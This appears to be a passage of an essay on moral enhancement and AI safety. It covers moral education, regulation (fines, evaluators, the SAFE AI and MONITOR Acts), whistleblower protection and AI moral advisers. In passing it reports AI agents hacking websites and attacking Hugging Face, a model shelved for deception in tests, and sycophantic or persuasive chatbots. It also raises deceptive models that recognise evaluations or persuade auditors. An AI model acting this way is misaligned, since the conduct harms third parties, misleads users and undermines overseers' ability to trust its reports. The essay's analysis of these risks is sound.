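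Some educational theorists complain that debates about AI and human enhancement largely ignore education. They argue that enhancement treats moral development as a quantity to increase, whereas education is a relationship in which people question their own values and learn what others need by talking to them. This is a fair criticism of Persson and Savulescu, who judge moral education by its broad historical record and hardly discuss how teaching methods differ. But advocates of moral education still have to show that it changes conduct, since even a good classroom conversation can leave conduct unchanged.

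### A whole generation or a few thousand people

Educating everyone would be slow. A child who starts school at five in 2027 will leave in 2040 and might run an AI laboratory at 35, in 2057. By then, on most current forecasts, the decisions that worry people today will be long past. Adults can learn too, and voters who cared more about strangers and future generations might demand better AI policy sooner, but one lesson a year would probably not change them much.

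One advantage of mass education is that it can reach a future attacker before anyone knows who he is. Suppose that willingness to cause mass harm follows a bell curve, and that one person in a million is willing enough to act. If schooling lowered everyone's willingness by 0.24 standard deviations, the same size as the school programmes' effect on helpful behaviour, only about 0.3 people in a million would still be willing enough to act. Among a million people with the means to cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would fall from 63% to 26%.

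This works only if the most dangerous person in a million responds to the lessons as much as his classmates do, which is doubtful. If people like him did not respond at all, the chance would stay at 63%.

Training a few thousand people now would avoid the long wait. They would include the engineers who test models, the managers and executives who approve releases, board members, and the officials who write and enforce the rules. A course on safety decisions would be far less intrusive than a drug, because employers already require training on security and harassment, and staff could argue with the teacher. A company might still use the course to teach loyalty, which is a reason to have outsiders design it.

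The likely benefit is modest. In the 2017 experiment, the teaching cut meat purchases by about an eighth. If training reduced each of five developers' chances of wrongly releasing a dangerous model by the same proportion, from 10% to 8.7%, the chance that at least one would do so would fall from 41% to 37%. Nobody knows whether training would affect release decisions as much as it affected meat purchases, and a laboratory whose staff became more careful would still face rivals whose staff had not.

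The 1,386 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* already seem to care about safety. People like them may gain more from practising what to do when a manager wants to reinterpret a bad result than from arguments about why the future matters. Existing studies suggest using real cases to teach people about one specific decision shortly before they face it, and repeating the lesson before its effect fades. AI tutors might make the practice cheaper.

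Laboratories could find out fairly quickly whether such training works by training a random half of their reviewers, planting a serious flaw in a routine safety report some months later, and recording who raises it. The reviewers should know in advance that such checks happen, but not when. The laboratories would need about 780 people, a little over half the number who signed the statement, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in reporting from 50% to 60%.

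## Can institutions make up for people's moral limits?

A reviewer who raises a serious flaw in a safety report does little good if her manager can ignore it. Many advocates of AI regulation would rather change the manager's situation than his character. They argue that ordinary people will act well enough if the law penalizes recklessness, inspectors can see what a company would prefer to hide, and an outsider can veto a release. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, a California Democrat, calls for a law under which Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise".

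Pope Leo XIV similarly told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that people now need institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice, according to Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He is probably right about the simplest principles. Hardly anyone thinks a company should keep quiet when its AI agents break into someone else's computers. But *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks that the company's agents had hacked a German website in May, and had not disclosed it. Those officials probably didn't need more moral insight, but a legal duty to report such incidents might have changed what they did. Known principles help less with disputes like the one between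 Amodei and Häggström about whether a careful laboratory should stop.

### Making restraint pay

In the earlier race between two selfish developers, each got 3 if both held back and 1 if both raced. A developer that raced alone got 5 and its rival got 0. Suppose a regulator now fines any developer that races, and let F be the fine in the same units.

| The rival's choice | Value of holding back | Value of racing | Holding back is better if |
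|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 0 | 1 − F | F > 1 |
| Holds back | 3 | 5 − F | F > 2 |

A fine above 2 makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. Both developers are as selfish as before, but each now gets 3 instead of 1. Altruism alone would produce the same result only if each developer cared about its rival's payoff more than two-thirds as much as its own.

The regulator also has to catch developers that race. If it detects racing with probability q, the expected fine is qF, so F has to exceed 2/q. With a 25% chance of detection, the fine must be above 8, which is more than a developer can win by racing, but with a 50% chance it only has to be above 4. Good inspectors can therefore replace very severe punishments. Better motives still help a little, since a developer that cares about its rival a fifth as much as about itself will hold back once the expected fine exceeds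 1.4 instead of 2.

Real fines may be too small. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, capped fines at $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). If launching a model 60 days early were worth $500 million to a company, one violation lasting all 60 days would cost it at most $60 million in fines.

Developers could also restrain each other without fines if each could check what the other was doing. Suppose they play the same game every month and agree to hold back as long as inspectors confirm that both are doing so. If one cheats, the other starts racing as soon as it finds out, and each then gets 1 a month. Suppose also that each month counts 90% as much as the month before. Keeping the agreement is then worth 30 in total. A developer that cheats gets 28.7 if it hides the cheating for six months and 30.9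 if it hides it for seven. So even selfish developers will keep the agreement if inspectors can catch cheating within six months.

This is a good reason to want outside evaluators at every leading laboratory, not just at those that volunteer. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) argues that the law should require independent monitors at all AI companies. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a narrower bill that would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own.

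No regulator can impose fines between countries, so international agreements depend heavily on verification. On 30 November 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Disclosure and independent checks could give governments some evidence of each other's restraint, but a promise to keep humans in control would not. The Compact is still only a plan, which Britain intends to pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI bill.

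### Inspectors, vetoes and lawsuits

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most capable AI models, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
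| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over releases | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Developers need approval before every release of an advanced model | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Status | Revised version of the July bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

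Outside evaluation mainly counteracts self-serving judgement. People who have spent a year building a model want it to be safe, and may interpret an ambiguous result accordingly. In the earlier example, the five well-meaning developers each had a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model. If an independent evaluator caught 70% of those mistakes and could stop the release, the chance that at least one developer released a dangerous model would fall from 41% to 14%. If the developers instead halved their own error rate, it would fall to 23%. The evaluator would catch fewer mistakes if it relied on the developers' tests.

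Who pays the evaluator also matters. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator might still be lenient with a laboratory that could hire someone else next year. The SAFE AI Act would avoid this problem by using government staff, but the government would have to find enough of them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that requiring models to pass tests before release is effective only if CAISI can keep up with every new model. It adds that because there are about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry.

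The United States has been moving from voluntary to compulsory AI evaluation. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that an executive order from President Trump set up a voluntary scheme. By December, the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

A power to veto public releases counteracts haste, and it can stop the single overoptimistic developer behind the unilateralist's curse. But it doesn't prevent damage that models cause before release. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The SAFE AI Act would cover this case better because its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which would let it ban fully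 automated AI research.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, but its timetable is a weakness. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, while most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, those measures would take effect around the end of 2028. That is well before any moral enhancement drug is likely to be ready, but Patel thinks AI might match the best human experts in every field by the time the measures start.

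Liability counteracts indifference to strangers. In the earlier race, a developer held back once it weighted harm to the public above 0.2. A court that made the developer pay for more than 20% of the harm would have the same effect, even if the developer cared about nobody else. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to fit that description.

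Liability works badly for the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage, and the company that built it is worth $500 billion. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $5 billion. If everyone dies, nobody can sue. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harm is what would give other AI rules consequences, but it also thinks someone still has to turn the principle into a workable legal standard.

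### Companies that bind themselves

AI labs' safety policies are meant to counteract weakness of will. Executives decide which test results would stop a release before they face the pressure of an approaching launch date. But the same executives can usually change the policy, which weakens it.

Anthropic has gone further and tried to reduce the influence of money on its board. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes the arrangements in the company's October filing to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold, through a separate company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this control after 90 days with fewer than three of them in that company.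 The trust's power has no end date, although an amendment could change it.

These arrangements should make it harder for investors to force a hasty release, but they offer less protection against sincere mistakes. A trustee with no shares may still believe that Anthropic has to stay ahead of less careful rivals, and that belief can make altruists race. The founders' special share also gives seven people a lot of power over a technology that could help a few people seize much more power.

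A board's legal powers may have little effect if employees refuse to accept its decisions. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors, most of whom had no financial stake in the company, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within a week Altman had returned and most of the directors who dismissed him had left the board. Whether or not the directors were right, freedom from financial interest didn't give them enough authority to carry out their decision.

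### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a company can sometimes follow its own safety standards. OpenAI was releasing models quickly at the time. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar). The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the company confirmed this later the same day (Ray). Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe whether a model stayed in the company or reached users.

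OpenAI's defenders can point out that nobody needed to be a saint for the company to hold back the model. Some employees had to test it honestly, others had to report an unwelcome result, and the leadership had to accept that result. A sceptic would reply that OpenAI may not have given up much. It already had a new flagship model on sale, and customers don't want a model that lies to them or exceeds its instructions. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned for a better model. The public also heard the news from a newspaper before it heard from the company.

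Both accounts could be true. The testing procedure gave the leaders information they might otherwise have lacked, but they still had to act on it. OpenAI had set its own bar, and less scrupulous leaders could have lowered it or called the deception a minor fault. If the MONITOR Act had been in force, they would also have had to persuade someone outside the company, so it would have mattered less who was in charge.

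### Three dismissals

A few days later, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In its first explanation, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

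On 9 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that they accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job and nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

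OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not give more detail about what the three had done. The researchers feared that the company's handling of the dismissals had made others less willing to disagree openly about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

OpenAI could be right. AI laboratories hold information that would help attackers, and they can't let every employee decide alone what to share. The unilateralist's curse applies here too. If many well-meaning employees can each disclose a secret, the one who most underestimates the danger may disclose it. But the researchers could also be right, in which case OpenAI punished people for helping to make outside evaluation work. Outsiders can't tell which account is correct without knowing what the researchers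 shared.

The dismissals may discourage other employees either way. Suppose ten engineers notice a dangerous fault, and each has an independent 30% chance of reporting it outside their team. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 97%. If fear for their jobs reduces each engineer's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to 40%. Protecting people who speak up can therefore make a report much more likely, even if most employees are only moderately brave.

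The law has not protected such people well. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024, because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The stated reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and that her colleagues know this.

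Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the things that worry AI researchers are legal. California's SB 53, now law, fills part of this gap. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, it protects whistleblowers at leading laboratories and requires the largest companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents. A law that protected only reports to officials might still not help someone in Korbak's position, whose dispute was about conversations with an outside evaluator. New safety rules would also strengthen the older whistleblower laws, because once hiding an incident is illegal, an engineer who reports the concealment is reporting a violation.

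These laws would reduce what engineers stand to lose by acting on their conscience, which was nearly $2 million in Kokotajlo's case, but they would not make engineers more conscientious.

### Who will build the institutions?

Persson and Savulescu could reply that institutions only move the problem, because people have to design them, vote for them, run them and obey them. If people care too little about strangers and the future, their laws will probably have the same fault. Persson and Savulescu doubt that liberal democracies will accept large sacrifices for distant people, since politicians who ask for such sacrifices tend to lose elections. Congress's handling of AI bills gives some support to their doubt. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

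Anthropic's draft bill also shows how hard it is to keep private interests out of the rules. Bot Mutiny, citing Politico, reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The bill would also override some state AI laws. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. He thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its concern for safety.

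Anthropic responded that the draft contained sensible policies it had been advocating since June. The company may sincerely believe that a narrow power to block models is wiser or more likely to pass. But it also stands to gain from limits on the government's power to block its products. Someone who wanted both safety and commercial success might find it hard to tell which had shaped her draft.

These are serious difficulties, but founding an institution takes less altruism than acting well without one. Both developers in the race are better off with the fine, so each has a selfish reason to support it even though neither would hold back alone. This might explain why so many AI companies have asked for regulation. The selfish reason doesn't apply to a developer that would rather race because it is confident of winning, or to one that hopes to write rules that mainly restrict its competitors.

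AI may also be an easier case for voters than the ones Persson and Savulescu have in mind. Limiting climate change requires people in rich countries to give up some comfort now, largely for the sake of people who live far away or in the future, whereas an AI catastrophe could soon kill the voters themselves. Hashim and colleagues mention a *Transformer* poll that found voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown, though some of them might change their minds if the slowdown delayed a medicine they needed.

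Institutions need modest virtue from most people and much more from a few. Engineers have to record test results accurately, voters have to tolerate some delay, and companies have to obey most rules without an inspector in the room. But an evaluator has to fail a model even when her next contract may depend on passing it. A Commerce Secretary with the power to halt AI models could use it against a company that had criticised the president and spare a friendlier one. Courts and public reasons for each decision would make such abuse harder, and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise due process. Still, somebody has to appoint honest people to these posts and let them do their work. Vetting and training would be more practical for a few hundred evaluators and officials than for a whole population.

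Persson and Savulescu's objection still largely holds for value lock-in. Most of the people who would live under permanently fixed values have not been born, so they can't vote, sue or report anything to an inspector. Today's voters could pass laws to keep important choices open for future generations, but only if enough voters care about people they will never meet.

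## Can an AI adviser improve a person's moral judgement?

An AI adviser could reach voters, engineers and executives much sooner than a new drug or school curriculum, because many of them already ask chatbots what to do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which nearly half of respondents under 30 said they had used AI for relationship advice. Most people get such advice from general products like ChatGPT, which run on language models (AI systems that learn to produce text from huge amounts of human writing). Philosophers have debated for about ten years what a purpose-built moral adviser should do, and they disagree mainly about how much of the thinking it should leave to the user.

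### From monitor to questioner

Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed a monitor in 2015. *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (Klincewicz 2016) describes software that would watch the user's surroundings, alert her to morally important situations, recommend an action and observe what she did. It might warn her that lack of sleep was making her more inclined than usual to judge actions only by their total benefit. She would choose from a list of values such as fairness, legality and family, and give each a weight between 0 and 1. The software would then score every possible action on every value, from −1 (fully compromises it) to 1 (fully upholds it), and use the weighted scores to recommend an action. She would decide whether to follow the advice.

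*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes an adviser that also starts from the user's own values, but she wouldn't have to express them as numbers. The adviser could work out her rules from her answers to sample cases, or she could pick a ready-made version, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one. It would then rank her options as an informed, impartial, unemotional and consistent judge who shared her values might. Since a psychopath could use it too, experts would add basic filters, for example against recommending murder or theft. Giubilini and Savulescu hope that surprising advice would make people think again. If the adviser told a committed utilitarian to give away half her income, she might decide to give a third, or conclude that utilitarianism asks too much.

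Klincewicz doubts that an adviser based on the user's values can correct bad ones. He imagines John, who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and doesn't report it because he is prejudiced against Chinese people. John may sincerely give fairness the highest weight and still think it doesn't apply here. Klincewicz would have the software tell John to report the officer, then argue for doing so using moral theories such as Kant's or utilitarianism. John would have to accept the argument or at least notice that he was rejecting it.

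In contrast, Lara and Jan Deckers designed an adviser that mostly asks questions, as Socrates did. It would check whether the user's facts are right, her concepts are clear and her conclusions follow. It would also tell her what the main ethical theories imply and warn her if her physical or mental state might be affecting her judgement. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara adds practice in imagining how other people think and feel. This design leaves the most work to the user, and Lara admits that only people who already want to examine their lives are likely to put up with it.

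More recent proposals personalise language models. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* criticises earlier designs for ignoring that people's values often change and that people may not recognise or state them. A personalised adviser might notice, for example, that someone who calls herself cautious has argued for every early launch in the past two years. She would then have to decide whether the adviser's description of her was accurate.

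### A friend's missing test result

Suppose an engineer at an AI laboratory learns that a colleague has left a failed safety test out of a report. The launch is three days away. The colleague is a friend, and before he told her what their conversation was about, she promised to keep it private.

She consults a monitor like Savulescu and Maslen's. She has given a weight of 1 to not harming others, 0.8 to close relationships and 0.5 to keeping promises. These weights and the scores below are invented.

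| Option | Not harming others | Relationships | Promises | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report it now | 0.8 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.32 |
| Talk to him, and report it tomorrow if he doesn't | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.24 |
| Say nothing | −0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 |

The monitor recommends talking to him first, which seems sensible. But it also ranks silence above reporting the failure now. If she had given relationships a weight of only 0.3, reporting now would rank above silence, with scores of 0.13 and −0.15. The advice depends on weights that few people could choose confidently and on scores that she can't easily check.

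Savulescu and Maslen would also let the system adjust the weights to match the user's behaviour. If the engineer ignored the advice and said nothing, the system might raise the weight of relationships to 1. Saying nothing would then score the same as talking to her friend, at 0.20 each. An adviser that learns from a person's behaviour may therefore start recommending what she does out of weakness.

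A Socratic assistant would first ask what she thinks she should do. She might answer that she has to keep quiet because she gave her word. It could ask whether she knows that he left the test out deliberately, what the fault could do to customers, and whether her promise covers a secret she hadn't yet heard. It could also ask whether she would want an engineer at another company to keep quiet in the same position. She might realise that she cares less about the promise than about avoiding a quarrel, and this would help her the next time a friend asked her to cover for him.

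She might also get better at defending her silence. Questions can steer people almost as well as answers can. An assistant that kept asking about her friend's career would probably lead her to a different decision from one that kept asking about the customers, so a neutral questioner is harder to make than Lara suggests.

### Influence without improvement

The newest experiment suggests that people don't always want an adviser that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people in the US and UK and showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as a worker's choice between a promotion and more time with his children. In 40% of cases, participants most wanted to consult the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the option those values seemed to oppose. In 31%, they chose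 the adviser that argued from their values and recommended the option those values seemed to favour. In the other 29%, they chose the one that recommended that same option but argued from different values.

Park and colleagues measured which advisers people liked, but did not test whether anyone's judgement improved. They also inferred each participant's preferred decision from a questionnaire, so some people who seemed to prefer an adviser that disagreed with them may simply have agreed with it. The preference weakened when participants chose advisers for new tasks. Participants rejected all the advisers in only 12% of choices when the task was to give advice, compared with 38% when the adviser would act for the user.

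Other experiments show that chatbots can change moral judgements quite easily. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot made their judgements stricter or more lenient, as instructed. The effects were large, at least 0.7 standard deviations, and had grown two weeks later, though the sample was small. Participants found both chatbots equally convincing and did not notice that one was trying to persuade them. A chatbot that can shift people's moral judgements equally well in either direction does not thereby improve them.

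Moral advice may sway people whether or not it comes with a good argument. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Everyone first read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument. Some knew the advice came from ChatGPT, while others thought it came from a moral adviser.

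| Source and form of the advice | Approved of pushing after advice to push | Approved after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

Removing the argument made no significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a painful dilemma. They ran the experiment in May 2023, using answers ChatGPT gave in December 2022. ChatGPT later stopped taking sides on this dilemma. They also chose a case in which advice had already proved unusually influential, so people may resist more when they know the subject well.

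The same figures show how often an adviser has to be right before its influence helps. Suppose that pushing the stranger is wrong, and that 60% of people would see this without any advice. If ChatGPT gives the right advice with an argument, 73% of people judge correctly, but only 30% do if it gives the wrong advice. ChatGPT would then have to give the right advice about 70% of the time just for people to judge as well as they would on their own.

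Some researchers have started to test whether language models reason well enough to give moral advice. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) tested open models, which anyone can download. They think a good moral assistant should work out what a general value requires in a particular situation, then check the likely consequences of each action against that value. For example, it might have to decide what loyalty requires of an engineer whose friend has hidden a failed test. The models varied considerably, and they had persistent trouble with abductive reasoning, which looks for the explanation or rule that best fits a case. Newer models would very probably do better. But even if a model got a perfect score, we still wouldn't know how it affects its users, who might take good advice without learning to reason better themselves.

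There is a little evidence about how AI affects the users themselves. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), people who discussed moral questions in groups with a supportive AI teammate gave reasons for their claims somewhat more often than people in groups without AI. A contrarian AI teammate made no difference. The improvement was in how people argued, and they may not have reached better conclusions.

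### Advisers that flatter

Commercial chatbots also tend to take the user's side, which is a serious fault in a moral adviser. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's members had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

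Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a franker chatbot. After eight rounds of conversation, the people with the flattering chatbot gave ratings about 25% higher for how much they were in the right, and about 10% lower for how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The flattering chatbot also mentioned the other person less often. Participants still rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

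The experiment measured what people intended to do, and they may have acted differently when they met the other person again. It also had no group without an adviser, so perhaps the franker chatbot made people more willing to apologise and the flattering one changed little. Either way, the results show that a frank adviser would be better but that people would tend to choose a flattering one. A company that trains its models on users' ratings therefore has a commercial reason to make those models worse at moral advice. If the engineer asked such a model about her friend, it might praise her loyalty without mentioning the customers.

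These findings give reason to doubt that executives will correct their own biases by consulting AI. An executive who wants to launch can describe the test results in her own words and keep asking until she gets an answer she likes.

### Advisers that persuade

An AI moral adviser that tried to persuade its users would be very good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations, most of them about British policy. The most persuasive humans were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as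 effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour.

AI's advantage in debate seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Human debaters wrote replies averaging 54 words and took about 95 seconds on each, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A company could therefore make a moral adviser less overwhelming by keeping its answers short and slow, although it would still argue about as well as a champion debater.

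Whether such persuasion is dangerous depends on who attempts it and why. Klincewicz wants his adviser to persuade John to report the officer, and John would probably be a better person if it succeeded. An adviser with the same skill could persuade an engineer that her laboratory's new model was safe even if it wasn't.

### Practice and misplaced trust

People who rely on an adviser may lose the ability to manage without it. Lara argues that advisers based on users' values leave users passive, because they can act on a recommendation without understanding how it follows from their beliefs. They would make the same mistakes as before whenever the adviser was unavailable. Savulescu and Maslen concede that their system might encourage deference more than deep reflection. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites a similar distinction by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who thinks it is easier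 to use AI to act as if one were more intelligent than to become more intelligent.

Frank (2019), in *What Do We Have to Lose?*, is less worried. She imagines a world where technology makes moral behaviour almost effortless, and ultimately rejects the worry that people who no longer struggled with their consciences would stop discovering new values and new kinds of harm. Moral struggle can also harm people. Nurses who can't do what they think right may become numb or burn out, although their distress sometimes drives them to expose bad practices. Frank assumes, however, that the technology gets morality right. If it doesn't, somebody has to notice its mistakes, and people who have stopped practising moral judgement will be worse at that.

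Some loss of skill could be worth accepting, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an engineer handles 70% of difficult ethical decisions well on her own and 90% with an adviser. After a year of relying on it, she would handle only 60% well without it. On average, she would still handle more decisions well than she did before, unless the adviser were missing or useless in more than two-thirds of cases. But this average hides the most important problem, which is that the adviser may fail in the few decisions where the stakes are highest.

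People may also wrongly treat an adviser's intelligence as a reason to trust its values. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies of what 3,895 British participants expected of a highly intelligent AI system. Participants expected a more intelligent system to be more moral, even in several studies that defined intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those are. They reasonably thought it would understand moral rules better, but they also thought it would care more about fairness, helping people and avoiding harm.

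One of the studies described either an AI system or a man called Tom whose intelligence suddenly rose from very low to superhuman. Trust in the AI system rose by about one standard deviation, while trust in Tom hardly changed. In the last study, participants expected a more intelligent system to be more dangerous as well as more trustworthy. Myers and Everett used descriptions of an imaginary system, so people might judge a real adviser differently after using it.

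Myers and Everett note that more capable models currently tend to match human moral intuitions better, which they attribute to deliberate safety training. A company that cut back on that training could still sell a very clever adviser, and customers who judged it by its cleverness would not notice the reduced training. Klincewicz hoped to improve people morally by using their excessive trust in machines, but that trust would also make them easy to mislead.

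### Asking a company's product about the company

The engineer's dilemma becomes harder if her own laboratory made the adviser. *AI as IA* warns that a company might program an adviser to nudge users towards choices that serve the company's interests. The nudge could be as slight as always suggesting one more internal conversation before contacting a regulator. Each suggestion would sound reasonable, but together they could keep most failures from being reported outside the company until after the launch. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, if staff rated such cautious answers highly during training.

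A misaligned adviser would be worse, because even its maker could not rely on it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of deception in tests, and a model with that fault would have been a poor judge of whether OpenAI should release it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that misaligned AI systems might use persuasion to influence the people who audit them. So laboratories would need substantial progress on alignment before they could safely rely on AI for moral advice about alignment.

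Giubilini and Savulescu discuss a related difficulty they call the "bootstrapping problem". If a treatment changes someone's moral outlook, she has to judge the result with the outlook it has changed. They think an adviser is better in this respect, because it is outside her and she can examine its answers without examining her own mind. They admit that this doesn't solve the problem, since she would still judge the adviser by the values she had given it.

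The circularity is less of a problem for ordinary questions. The engineer doesn't need a perfectly aligned adviser to learn what the law says about reporting, or to practise what she will say to her friend. She can check the law herself, and a bad rehearsal does little damage. The circularity is most serious when she asks whether the laboratory's model is safe enough to release, because she may have no independent way to check the answer.

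One remedy is to ask several advisers from different companies. If three advisers are each wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 10% of the time. If half of each adviser's mistakes are shared by all three, the majority will be wrong about 13% of the time, which is still better than a single adviser. Rival companies also have no reason to protect each other's secrets. But their models learn from much of the same writing, and all the companies would benefit if people believed that AI development should continue. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* describes an adviser built from several language models. The mistakes of models in such a design would be much less independent if they all came from one company.

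*AI as IA* recommends that advisers always give a detailed justification. This would let a colleague, a journalist or a court find a weak step in the argument afterwards. It would help the user less at the time if people follow advice as readily without an argument as with one. A language model's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its answer.

Outside evaluators could test advisers on cases where people already know what went wrong, such as the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They could also present the same case twice, once naming the adviser's maker and once naming a rival. If the adviser recommended reporting the rival more often, that would reveal a bias no single user could see. *AI as IA* suggests that moral advisers could be certified much as human experts are, though certification would probably be optional. But a deceptive model might recognise the tests, and no past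 case settles whether a careful laboratory should keep racing or stop.

Users can also prepare themselves. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some success with a brief lesson about AI, and Krügel and colleagues think people also need to learn some ethics. With these precautions, the engineer could reasonably use an adviser to find gaps in her thinking. She should still take the missing test result to someone who can look at the original data and has no stake in the launch.

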